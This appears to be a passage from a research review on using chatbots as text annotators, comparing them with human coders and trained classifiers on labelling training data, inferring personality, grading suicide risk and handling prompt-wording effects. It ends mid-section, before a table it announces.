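Pangakis and Wolken trained three kinds of classifier on human labels and, separately, on GPT-4's labels to measure how much accuracy is lost by using GPT-4's. They scored all the classifiers against human labels. The table gives medians over the 14 tasks.

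| Annotator | Training labels | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none (few-shot prompt) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 1,000 human | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT | 1,000 GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| DistilBERT | 1,000 human | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT | 1,000 GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 human | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

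Pangakis and Wolken report a median F1 gap of 0.039 between classifiers trained on human labels and those trained on GPT-4's, and conclude that the two perform comparably. That is about right for BERT, which also nearly matched GPT-4 itself. But median F1 fell by 0.10 for DistilBERT and 0.13 for RoBERTa when GPT-4's labels replaced human ones, so the size of the gap depends on the classifier. All three classifiers still did better with GPT-4's labels than with only 250 human labels, which gave median F1 scores between 0.34 and 0.37.

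F1 also doesn't show which kind of mistake a classifier tends to make. GPT-4 applied labels to too many texts, and BERT trained on its labels did the same. If the median precision and recall came from a single task, BERT trained on GPT-4's labels would report about 48% more positive texts than the human coders found, while BERT trained on human labels would report about 24% fewer. A researcher who wants to find nearly all the relevant texts and review them by hand might prefer the model trained on GPT-4's labels. A researcher estimating how common something is would need to correct the counts from either model.

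Adding more training texts labelled by the same chatbot won't remove its systematic errors. With an early version of one prompt, GPT-4 labelled political speeches as being about immigration whenever they mentioned a foreign country. Pangakis and Wolken noticed this because they had compared its labels with human ones, and they rewrote the prompt before producing the training set. Without that check, the classifier could have learned to label speeches about foreign wars as being about immigration.

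## Inferring personality from text

Stance and sentiment are properties of a text, so readers who disagree about them can argue from its wording, but a personality label describes the author. An irritable post about a cancelled train doesn't show whether the writer is usually anxious or was late for a job interview that day. Most researchers therefore use the author's scores on a personality questionnaire as reference labels and test how well a chatbot can predict them.

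Some studies measure personality with questionnaires, which record how people see themselves. Others use ratings from observers, who may be old friends or strangers who have watched a short video. Strangers of this kind rated the people in the transcripts that Amin and colleagues used. A chatbot that picks up the impression someone makes could agree with strangers' ratings and still disagree with the person's own.

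Some datasets use types instead of traits. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into one of two categories on each of four dimensions, such as extraversion or introversion. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2023) chose the Big Five for *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?* because MBTI remains controversial among academics. Types also lose information, because a person just over the cut-off gets the same label as the most outgoing person in the sample, and a different label from someone almost identical just below it. Splitting Big Five scores into "high" and "low" creates the same problem.

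### From correlation to accuracy

Psychologists usually report the correlation r between predicted and self-reported scores, which is 1 when the two line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Computer scientists more often report accuracy on high-or-low labels. If the two sets of scores are jointly normal (bell-shaped, with a straight-line relationship) and each is split at its own median, one measure converts into the other:

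accuracy = 0.5 + arcsin(r) / π

A geometric picture shows why. Two lines cross at an angle whose cosine is r, and points are scattered in a round cloud centred on the crossing. Each point's positions along the two lines behave like two scores with correlation r. As r rises, the angle between the lines narrows, and fewer points are above the middle on one line and below it on the other.

An r of 0.1 corresponds to an accuracy of 53%, 0.29 to 59%, and 0.5 to 67%. The formula also gives the chance of correctly picking which of two random people has the higher score, so GPT-4's average of 54% in Amin's second test corresponds to an r of about 0.14.

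### Posts, essays and interviews

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate five personality traits of 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. The models received each user's latest 200 status updates, about 3,400 words, in batches of 20 and rated each batch from 1 to 5 on every trait. The researchers then averaged the ratings. The average correlation with the questionnaire was 0.29 across both models and all five traits.

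Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, tested GPT-4o on two public datasets. One contains essays by 2,347 psychology students who spent 20 minutes writing whatever came to mind. The other contains tweets by 294 people, most of whom have 100 each.

In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini to infer personality from interviews with 518 American adults, including firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis. The interviewees talked about the previous day and experiences such as coping with stress.

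The table gives the correlations for prompts without examples. The last column converts the average with the formula above.

| Study and model | Text per person | Open. | Consc. | Extra. | Agree. | Neur. | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz, GPT-3.5 | Facebook, 3,400 words | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 59% |
| Peters and Matz, GPT-4 | Facebook, 3,400 words | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 60% |
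| Piastra and Catellani, GPT-4o | Essays, 750 words | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 59% |
| Piastra and Catellani, GPT-4o | Tweets, 1,400 words | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | Interviews, 3,000 words | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 50% |

Even with the best of these results, a model would place four in ten people on the wrong side of the median. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* reports similar figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of Facebook posts. The correlations range from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness, after correction for errors in the questionnaire.

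Ji and colleagues used the same essays and tweets but scored whether each trait was correctly labelled high or low. GPT-3.5 was right 57.4% of the time on the essays, which corresponds to an r of 0.23, not far below GPT-4o's 0.27. Gains from newer models have been much smaller for personality than for stance.

Their Twitter results overstate accuracy. The test set was a tenth of the 294 users, or about 30 people, so one person's result could change the accuracy on a trait by more than three percentage points. Average accuracy on this test set was 60.7% with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. In a later analysis that seems to cover the whole dataset, the same prompt averaged 55.5%, close to what Piastra and Catellani's correlations imply.

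### How much text is enough

The interviews were four times as long as the essays, but GPT-5 mini could infer almost nothing from them about the speakers' questionnaire scores. A weak model doesn't fully explain this, because three other models had also done poorly on the same interviews in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025). Their best correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait got above 0.15.

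When GPT-4o mini received only the first 100 or so words of each interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With about 1,000 words, they reached 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and the full transcript did no better. On Facebook, too, most correlations were close to their maximum well before the 200th update. One tweet per person gives a researcher very little information, but after a page or two, the kind of text seems to matter more than the amount. For example, people who answer set questions about a stressful job may talk mostly about the job.

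The studies also used different questionnaires. The interview and Twitter studies, which have the lowest correlations, both used a ten-item questionnaire with two items per trait. In the interview sample, the two openness items had a reliability of only 0.43, so even an error-free measure of openness would be expected to correlate with their score at no more than √0.43, or about 0.66. This kind of measurement error explains some of the shortfall on Twitter, but it can't reduce a real correlation of 0.3 to zero.

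Free narratives have given better results. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, used seven commercial models to score streams of thought and daily video diaries. They report that the models' scores agreed with participants' self-reports at least as closely as benchmarks such as ratings by people who know the participants usually do. Averaging the models' scores worked best.

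Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, report results for problem traits, such as detachment and disinhibition, in 108 of the diarists. Each had recorded about 15 one-minute entries, totalling some 1,800 words. Correlations with self-reports averaged 0.42, or 64% on the accuracy scale, and were highest for negative affectivity. That average is higher than any figure in the table, but the comparison favours the diaries because participants rated themselves at the end of the same days they described, and the statistical model removed some day-to-day noise before computing the correlations.

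### Models trained on questionnaire scores

Peters and Matz compare their results with those of an earlier model that other researchers trained on Facebook text and questionnaire scores. That model's correlations averaged 0.37, which is equivalent to 62%, compared with 60% for GPT-4. The difference is small given that the GPT-4 method needs no training data.

On the student essays, GPT-3.5 got 57.4% accuracy, about the same as the 57.3% from a RoBERTa model that Ji and colleagues fine-tuned themselves. They also quote 80.9% for the best trained model, a number they took from that model's original paper. That figure deserves suspicion, because it implies a correlation of about 0.82 between the model's predictions and the students' questionnaire scores. *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2023) cites a correlation of 0.79 between people's answers to one standard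 44-item questionnaire and their own answers two months later. The model would have to predict students' scores from one essay slightly better than the students' own earlier answers could.

*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) also found that GPT-4 and four smaller open models did no better than the strongest earlier systems at labelling personality traits as high or low. If those systems' scores are inflated, the comparison is weak evidence of how well the chatbots infer personality.

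Training made the largest difference on the interviews. In two runs, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the second run, the correlations were 0.72 for conscientiousness, 0.63 for agreeableness, 0.40 for neuroticism, 0.17 for extraversion and −0.14 for openness.

The model may have predicted personality partly by identifying which study a transcript came from. The data came from five studies with different kinds of participants and different questions, so a transcript often reveals its source. If firefighters scored higher than injured patients on a trait, for example, recognising firefighters would help to predict it. Consistent with this, the model did best on agreeableness and conscientiousness, two traits on which the average participant scored below the midpoint of the scale while the students and Twitter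 users scored above it. A simpler trained model also did as well with 82 training participants as with 414, as one would expect if it were learning only differences between groups. Correlations within each group would show whether this happened.

Still, training has also helped outside these interviews. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that agreement with self-reports rose as researchers customised the model more, and that prompting without examples did worst.

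### Friends and strangers as judges

Peters and Matz compared the models, whose correlation was 0.3, with friends who had rated 68 of the Facebook users. The friends' ratings correlated with the users' self-reports at 0.30 on average, and Peters and Matz conclude that the models are on a par with human observers. But with 68 people, a correlation of 0.30 on a single trait is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.51, and the friends answered only ten items.

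The University of Michigan's press release about Wright's study, *Say what's on your mind*, makes the bolder claim that the models' scores often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did. The release then says that the study did not test the models against friends or family. The comparison is with levels of agreement from other studies of different people.

Derner and colleagues made a fairer comparison between GPT-3.5 and strangers, because both had the same text. They asked 155 Czech people over the age of 15 to write four short letters for set scenarios: a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. GPT-3.5 and two trained raters, neither of them a psychologist, scored each letter on the same scales. GPT-3.5 was competitive with the raters. But two people are a small sample of human judgement, and a cover letter written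 to impress an employer may not reveal much to any reader.

Chatbots may also misread text in the same ways people do. On conscientiousness, the GPT models in the Facebook study agreed with the friends more than either agreed with the users. Perhaps the friends saw something the users did not, or posts about deadlines and gym visits gave the friends and the models the same false impression.

### Gender, age and stereotypes

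Women in the Facebook sample rated themselves slightly more agreeable than the men did, by about 0.15 standard deviations based on the reported test statistics. In GPT-4's ratings, the gap was about 0.9. The women also rated themselves about 0.4 standard deviations higher on neuroticism, but GPT-4's ratings showed no significant difference. Anyone using GPT-4's ratings to study sex differences would therefore greatly overestimate the self-reported gap in agreeableness and miss the one in neuroticism.

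GPT-4's ratings were further from men's self-reports than from women's on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, but further from women's on extraversion. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness, but GPT-4 did not. Correlations with self-reports were about as strong for men as for women, and for older as for younger users. The models therefore ranked people within each gender about equally well, but placed men and women wrongly relative to each other.

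These gaps don't prove that the models stereotype, since women may write more warmly on Facebook than they describe themselves in a questionnaire. Ji and colleagues tested stereotyping more directly by adding the writer's gender to the prompt and leaving the tweets unchanged. Without gender in the prompt, ChatGPT labelled 75% of the women high on openness, compared with 51% according to the questionnaire. With gender added, that share rose to 82%, and the share labelled high on agreeableness rose by about 8 points. Adding age made ChatGPT label older writers low on openness more often. Neither gender nor age improved accuracy, and age lowered it from 55.5% to 54.0%.

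### Skewed ratings

Derner and colleagues found a "positivity bias" in ChatGPT's ratings on all five traits. The models that Zhu, Jin and Coifman tested gave far too many high scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness. But both GPT models rated Facebook users as less agreeable, less conscientious and more neurotic than the users rated themselves.

The most extreme case is neuroticism in the student essays. Converted to a scale from 1 to 5, the students' self-ratings averaged 3.0 and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 4.5. Students who write down every passing thought probably write down a lot of worries, and GPT-4o seems to have treated these as signs of a lasting trait. The correlation was still 0.28, because raising everyone's score by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. But a researcher who used GPT-4o's ratings to label everyone above the midpoint "neurotic" would have put nearly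 the whole class in that group. The formula for converting correlation to accuracy doesn't describe that researcher's accuracy, since it assumes that each set of scores is split at its own median.

Average error can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making poor predictions look accurate. GPT-4o's openness scores for the tweets were close to the self-reports because both were mostly high, but the correlation between them was slightly negative. Its stated confidence in those scores averaged 0.79 out of 1, among the highest for any trait.

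### Whether the scores are useful for research on groups

Personality scores that correlate at 0.3 with self-reports are too inaccurate for decisions about individuals, but researchers who study groups can tolerate a lot of random error. Suppose self-reported extraversion correlates at 0.20 with some outcome, such as number of friends. If a chatbot's extraversion scores correlate at 0.30 with the self-reports and their errors are unrelated to the outcome, the expected correlation between the chatbot's scores and the outcome is 0.06. A study needs about 190 people to detect a correlation of 0.20 reliably and about 2,200 to detect one of 0.06. An archive of a million social media accounts is easily large enough, and none of the account holders has to fill in a questionnaire.

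The argument depends on the errors being unrelated to the outcome. They clearly are related when the outcome is gender, and they may be in many other studies, because the chatbot's scores depend partly on what people write about. Posting about an illness may raise someone's neuroticism score, and a researcher would then mistake this for evidence that neurotic people are ill more often.

The same problem affects some of the evidence in favour of the scores. Wright and colleagues found that the models' trait scores predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health, a useful test against something other than a trait questionnaire. But the diary prompt asked people what had happened and how they had felt, so scores based on such entries could predict reported feelings partly because the entries describe them. Ringwald and colleagues offer a stricter test, since clinical interviews before the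 diaries began also found more psychopathology in people whose diaries the models scored higher.

Self-reports are a flawed standard. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) lists their weaknesses as people's wish to look good, fatigue from long questionnaires and the difficulty of capturing how behaviour varies with the situation. A chatbot could in principle describe someone more accurately than they describe themselves, yet correlate poorly with the questionnaire and be judged inaccurate. But unless its scores also predict how people behave or how others see them, researchers cannot tell whether its disagreement with the questionnaire comes from insight or error.

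For now, the scores are easiest to defend as a rough ranking of people of similar gender and age who wrote the same kind of text. Using them to compare the average personality of different groups is much riskier. A researcher who wants to do that could ask a few hundred people from each group to complete a full-length questionnaire, and check whether the chatbot's ratings show the same gaps between groups as the questionnaire does.

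## Labelling suicidal ideation

Researchers have tested chatbots on suicidal ideation with three very different tasks: telling posts in a suicide or depression forum from posts elsewhere, grading how much risk a person's writing shows, and judging a case description written for the test. Authors use phrases like "suicide risk" and "suicide detection" for all three, so readers can easily mistake a high score on one task for evidence about another.

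### Sorting forums and grading risk

In the first test by Amin and colleagues, ChatGPT only tied with a bag-of-words model at sorting posts by forum, and most posts can be sorted that way by subject. An annotator who grades posts from a single suicide forum can't rely on the subject, because nearly everyone there writes about suicide. The annotator has to work out whether the writer has a plan, intends to act on it, or is asking on behalf of a friend.

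In a competition held before ChatGPT existed, grading suicide risk proved much harder than detecting it. Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019), in *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*, had teams grade 125 users of the Reddit forum SuicideWatch as being at no, low, moderate or severe risk. The winning system had an F1 of 0.922 for separating users at any risk from those at none, but its F1 averaged over the four levels was only 0.481. Flagging every user would already have scored 0.853 on the first measure, because 93 of the 125 had a label of low risk or above. For separating moderate and severe risk from the rest, the winner scored 0.776, slightly below the 0.780 that flagging everyone would have scored.

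### How closely clinicians agree about forum posts

The competition's data came from *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018), which introduced what researchers now call the University of Maryland dataset. Each label applies to a person and is based on everything they posted to SuicideWatch. Four specialists in suicide assessment independently graded the suicide risk of 245 users, and their agreement averaged an alpha of 0.81. The two specialists who received a detailed list of risk factors agreed more closely (0.84) than the two who received only one-sentence definitions of the levels (0.77). Trained clinicians can therefore grade risk fairly consistently from posts alone.

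Crowd workers with the detailed instructions reached an alpha of only 0.55. Their consensus matched the specialists' on 123 of the 245 users, and most of their errors overstated the risk. They rated 96 users as being at severe risk, compared with the specialists' 44. Shing and colleagues prefer overstating risk to understating it when someone will review the flagged cases. In a study of how common severe risk is, however, these errors would more than double the estimate.

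The 2019 competition nevertheless used crowd labels for both training and testing, partly so that the two sets would match. This rewarded systems for copying the crowd's tendency to overstate risk.

### GPT-3.5 and fine-tuned classifiers

*ChatGPT for Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 172 users from the Maryland dataset. The prompt contained the original annotators' definitions of the four risk levels, and the few-shot version added two labelled examples of each level. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned two compact versions of BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, on 561 users. The table gives GPT-3.5's results at a temperature of 0.1, where it did best.

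| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, fine-tuned | 0.865 | 0.861 | 0.865 | 0.869 | – |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.804 | 0.771 | 0.745 | – |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.6% |

Ghanadian and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that ALBERT outperformed GPT-3.5. But the zero-shot figures can't all be averages over the four levels, because an average recall of 1.00 would mean that GPT-3.5 had graded every user correctly, and its accuracy would also be 1.00. The figures can't describe a single level either, because it would have to contain about 16% of the users, and the four levels contain 12%, 24%, 27% and 37%.

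Ranked by accuracy instead, zero-shot GPT-3.5 is slightly ahead of ALBERT. If the five users it gave no answer for count as mistakes, its accuracy falls to about 0.85, slightly below ALBERT's. Both models' accuracy is surprisingly high for this task. The most accurate team in the 2019 competition graded 59% of users correctly, though on a different test set. The study is therefore weak evidence that either method grades risk well.

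Adding examples to the prompt reduced the number of users for whom the chatbot gave no answer from five to one. It also made accuracy less sensitive to temperature. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.54 without examples, but only from 0.81 to 0.75 with them.

In a later competition, in 2024, the organisers told teams the risk level that specialists had assigned to each user and asked them to find the passages that supported it (*Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models*, 2024). The competition therefore didn't test whether teams could assign risk levels themselves.

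### The Columbia scale

Clinicians often assess risk with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions about increasingly serious thoughts and actions. The screening version covers a wish to be dead, thoughts of killing oneself, thoughts of how to do it, some intention to act, a worked-out plan, and any action or preparation.

Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, turned the scale's questions into grades from 1 to 6, with 0 for posts unrelated to suicide. Psychologists and trained assessors graded about 1,200 short SuicideWatch posts, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.82. Five chatbots then graded the same posts without being shown any examples. Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini each matched the human grade on 73% of posts, Mistral's Pixtral Large on 71%, a LLaMA model on 66%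 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 60%. A simple trained classifier matched it on 56%.

Most of the chatbots' mistakes were a single grade off. Patil and colleagues also report weighted kappas of between 0.83 and 0.88. A weighted kappa penalises small errors less than large ones, so these values are probably not comparable with the human annotators' 0.82, which appears to be an unweighted kappa.

An error of one grade can change whether someone is classed as high risk. Claude and o3-mini often confused grade 3 (thoughts about how to attempt suicide) with grade 4 (some intention to act), and the Columbia screening form marks a yes to the question about intention as high risk.

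Even scales with the same labels can define them differently. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026) and *Beyond the Flag* (2026) both sort posts into "indicator", "ideation", "behavior" and "attempt". The first labels active suicidal thoughts without a plan "ideation" and thoughts with a plan "behavior". The second labels active thoughts "behavior" and an imminent plan "attempt". A chatbot that followed one paper's definitions perfectly would be marked wrong on some of the other's posts.

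### Journal entries and crisis chats

Two peer-reviewed studies from 2025 compared chatbots with several clinicians on texts from outside Reddit. In *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025), five clinicians graded 125 invented journal entries as no, low, moderate or high risk. They received almost no instructions and agreed much less than the annotators of the Maryland data did, with a kappa of 0.54. On the 42 entries they felt least confident about, kappa was 0.12.

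The researchers also combined the grades of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. The combined grade matched the clinicians' consensus on 66% of entries. When the researchers reduced the grades to intervening (moderate or high) or not intervening, agreement rose to 92%. The combined grade correctly identified 94% of the texts that showed risk (sensitivity) and 91% of those that didn't (specificity).

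Those results may overstate how well the models perform. GPT-4o Mini, one of the five models, wrote the entries, and real patients may express themselves less clearly. The two-way split also removes most of the disagreement. The clinicians rated 55 entries as no risk and the combined models only 31, but confusing "none" with "low" doesn't count as an error when both mean "do not intervene". Several of the researchers work for NeuroFlow, which runs the kind of journaling platform that would use such a system.

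*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. Four trained counsellors completed a 16-item checklist of risk factors for each transcript, and the total placed it at one of four risk levels. The counsellors agreed most on low risk (an alpha of 0.91), less on very high (0.76) and moderate risk (0.67), and least on high risk (0.63).

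Without examples, Mixtral, an open-weight model, found only 5% of the high-risk cases and 6% of the very-high-risk ones. Yet at temperature zero its repeated runs agreed perfectly on both levels, so its labels were reliable but not valid. Adding examples raised the shares it found to 48% and 31%.

The set-up probably explains part of the failure. Thomas and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model and gave it at most five excerpts per question, while half of the very-high-risk users had written at least 370 messages. The software may therefore never have passed the decisive message to the model. Both studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so neither shows how well current models would do.

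### Case descriptions

Levkovich and Elyoseph (2023), in *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4*, used four versions of a story about a fictional patient, varying whether she felt she was a burden to others and whether she felt she didn't belong. Both factors are central to the interpersonal theory of suicide. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each version three times and rated her on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with published ratings from 379 Israeli mental health professionals. The table gives the average ratings for the likelihood of a suicide attempt.

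| Rater | Neither factor | Not belonging | Burden | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

GPT-4's average ratings were close to the professionals'. GPT-3.5 rated the risk too low in every version, especially the most serious one. The professionals differed considerably from one another, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.3 points, so GPT-4's averages were closer to theirs than most individual professionals' ratings would be.

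For suicidal thoughts, however, GPT-3.5's average rating was closer to the professionals', and GPT-4's was higher than theirs. Levkovich and Elyoseph suggest in their abstract that GPT-4 seems more precise here, but they later acknowledge that they can't tell whether it overestimated or the professionals underestimated. The patient is fictional, so there is no correct answer to check the ratings against. The test also has only four closely related texts, and each states the relevant factors explicitly, whereas readers may have to infer them from a forum post.

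*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, a more recent study, used people's ratings of their own risk as the reference. GPT-4 agreed with those ratings in 80% of the cases involving suicidality or self-harm, and Claude in 78%. A clinician may have rated the same cases differently.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Most test sets contain a far higher proportion of texts showing risk than an ordinary collection of posts does. Suppose 1% of 10,000 posts show real risk, and an annotator has a sensitivity and specificity of 91.2%, the average recall ChatGPT achieved in Amin's forum test. The last column repeats the calculation with RoBERTa's 97.4%.

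| | At 91.2% | At 97.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Posts showing risk that the annotator flags | 91 | 97 |
| Posts showing risk that the annotator misses | 9 | 3 |
| Other posts that the annotator flags | 871 | 257 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9.5% | 27% |

The false alarms outnumber the correct flags because only 100 posts showed real risk and 9,900 did not. If half the posts had shown real risk, 91% of the flags would have been correct at the lower accuracy and 97% at the higher one.

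The share of correct flags in Holley's results also depends on the base rate. The clinicians would have intervened on 40% of the test entries, and about 87% of the models' flags were right. If the base rate were 1%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, 9.5% of the flags would be right.

### Friends, past attempts, jokes and refusals

Some false alarms come from posts about other people. Zirikly and colleagues found that several of the competition's systems flagged users who were asking for advice about a friend or relative. A prompt can address this with an explicit rule, such as the instruction in *Beyond the Flag* to put concern about someone else at the lowest level.

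Accounts of the past are hard to grade partly because the scales treat them differently. The Columbia form has separate questions about actions over a lifetime and in the past three months, but Patil and colleagues left these time limits out of their prompt. When a post mentioned an attempt from the previous year, three of the models gave it the top grade, one gave it a 5 and one a 4. Under the Maryland instructions, annotators could never lower a grade, even if the writer later said that the danger had passed, so a chatbot that judged the writer's present state would be marked wrong.

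Chatbots may mistake figurative language for suicidal ideation, as when people say that homework is killing them or that they died laughing. The studies of graded risk provide little evidence of how often this happens, because most of their texts come from suicide forums and crisis services, where few people write that way. Messages between teenagers would be a harder test of whether chatbots can tell the difference.

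Chatbots can also mistake general distress for suicidal thoughts. In Patil's study, Mistral's model and Gemini often assigned one of the lowest suicidal grades to posts that the annotators had marked as unrelated to suicide. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* reports a similar problem with GPT-4o mini, which didn't separate depression and anxiety well enough from suicide-related language when it was given no examples. The study switched to a prompt with a shortened codebook and eight labelled examples.

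Some chatbots rate severity too low and others too high. Compared with the human raters, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral tended to underrate risk, while GPT-4 overrated suicidal thoughts and Holley's combined models often rated risk as low where the clinicians found none. Researchers therefore can't assume that a chatbot will overrate risk rather than underrate it, or correct every chatbot's ratings in the same direction.

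A chatbot may also refuse to answer, or return a warning and a helpline number without a label. In Ghanadian's zero-shot test, GPT-3.5's five missing answers all concerned users at low or moderate risk. These levels are the hardest to tell apart, so leaving those users out probably made its accuracy look better. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) had 17 open-weight models label 11,189 conversations from Chinese group chats and ignored refusals and unreadable answers when counting votes. At least two-thirds of the remaining votes were for the same label in only 64% of the conversations, and the researchers excluded the rest from training and evaluation. Studies that ignore refusals should report how many there were at each level of risk, because otherwise the most serious texts could be excluded without readers knowing.

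### Labels for research

A researcher who needs only a total can correct it for the annotator's error rates. In the example above, the annotator flags 9.6% of posts when 1% show real risk, and this formula recovers the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is 100% minus specificity, or 8.8% here, and the formula gives 1%. But the result depends heavily on that rate, and a researcher who believed it was 8.0% would calculate a true share of about 2% instead of 1%. Rare labels also make error rates hard to measure, since a random sample of 1,000 posts would contain only about ten that show real risk. A more efficient method is to have experts label a large share of the flagged posts and a random sample of the others, then weight the results to account for the different sampling rates.

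The evidence supports using chatbots for broad labels, such as whether a text expresses suicidal thoughts, if experts have checked the labels on texts from the same source. It gives much less support to analyses that depend on the difference between neighbouring grades. Even the best chatbot in Patil's study disagreed with the human grade on more than a quarter of posts. Comparing groups requires the same check within each group, because teenagers, for example, may joke about death more often than adults.

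### Clinical screening

Screening means deciding which individuals need help, so mistakes that cancel out in a total still harm someone. At 91.2% accuracy, reading only the flagged posts would cut a service's load from 10,000 posts to 962, but the service would miss nine of the 100 posts that showed real risk.

Screening also has to find people who haven't disclosed anything. In another part of the 2019 competition, teams graded users' risk using only their Reddit posts outside SuicideWatch and other mental health forums. The best official F1 score, averaged over the three risk levels, was 0.268.

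Expressed suicidal ideation also only partly predicts future behaviour. Zirikly and colleagues cite a review of 70 studies on people who died by suicide. Among those who weren't receiving psychiatric treatment, 80% had denied suicidal thoughts when a general practitioner asked, so an annotator would have missed them even if it had labelled every statement correctly.

None of the studies of graded posts, journal entries or crisis chats tracked what later happened to the writers, so their scores measure agreement with human readers and can't show whether a flag predicts an attempt. On this evidence, a chatbot could help decide the order in which trained staff read messages, as long as they still read every one. The evidence doesn't justify leaving a message unread because a chatbot labelled it low risk. Justifying that would require a trial in the service concerned that checks the labels against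 patients' later outcomes.

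## Experiments on instructions and context, and why context-dependent labels are harder

A chatbot may mislabel a post because the prompt is badly worded, the model is weak, or the post leaves out something the reader needs to know. Comparing scores across studies can't separate these causes, because the studies used different prompts, models and texts. Researchers have therefore run experiments that keep the texts the same and change one thing at a time, such as the instructions, the examples or the name of the author's party.

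### Wording, definitions and answer format

Reiss (2023), in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, had GPT-3.5 label 234 German web pages as news or not news, using ten versions of the instructions. Two versions were identical except that one used "classify" and "classification" where the other used "rate" and "rating". Alpha between their labels was at most 0.6, even when Reiss ran each prompt ten times and took the majority answer, which removes most of the model's randomness. Across all 45 pairs of versions, alpha for single answers averaged 0.43. A brief trial of GPT-4 on some of the least consistent prompts gave much steadier labels.

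Small models from 2024 were still sensitive to wording. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person or a place. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B used each prompt to sort 500 questions. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81%, and Llama's from 39% to 76%. GPT-4o mini did best when told directly to examine the question's meaning, and worst when asked what kind of answer the questioner would expect.

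Liu also took a majority vote across prompts. GPT-4o mini's labels from two single prompts matched 71% of the time on average, while the majority labels from two sets of ten prompts matched 95% of the time. Voting also raised accuracy by about 9%, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the prompts produce.

In a second task, the models rated the truth of 1,200 fact-checked statements on a six-step scale. Liu concludes that rewording the prompt has little effect on tasks based on factual knowledge, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o mini's scores varied by less than two points across prompts, though they included partial credit for near misses. Pairs of prompts produced identical labels for between 46% and 71% of the statements, which is no better than for the questions.

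Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, tested 16 prompts that combined four choices: whether to define the labels, ask for an explanation, ask for a probability for each label instead of a single label, and shorten the wording. Three models from 2023 judged whether comments were toxic, how positive film reviews were, how headlines about gun violence framed the issue, and whether one tweet supported, denied, questioned or merely commented on another. The table shows how each choice changed ChatGPT's accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the other choices.

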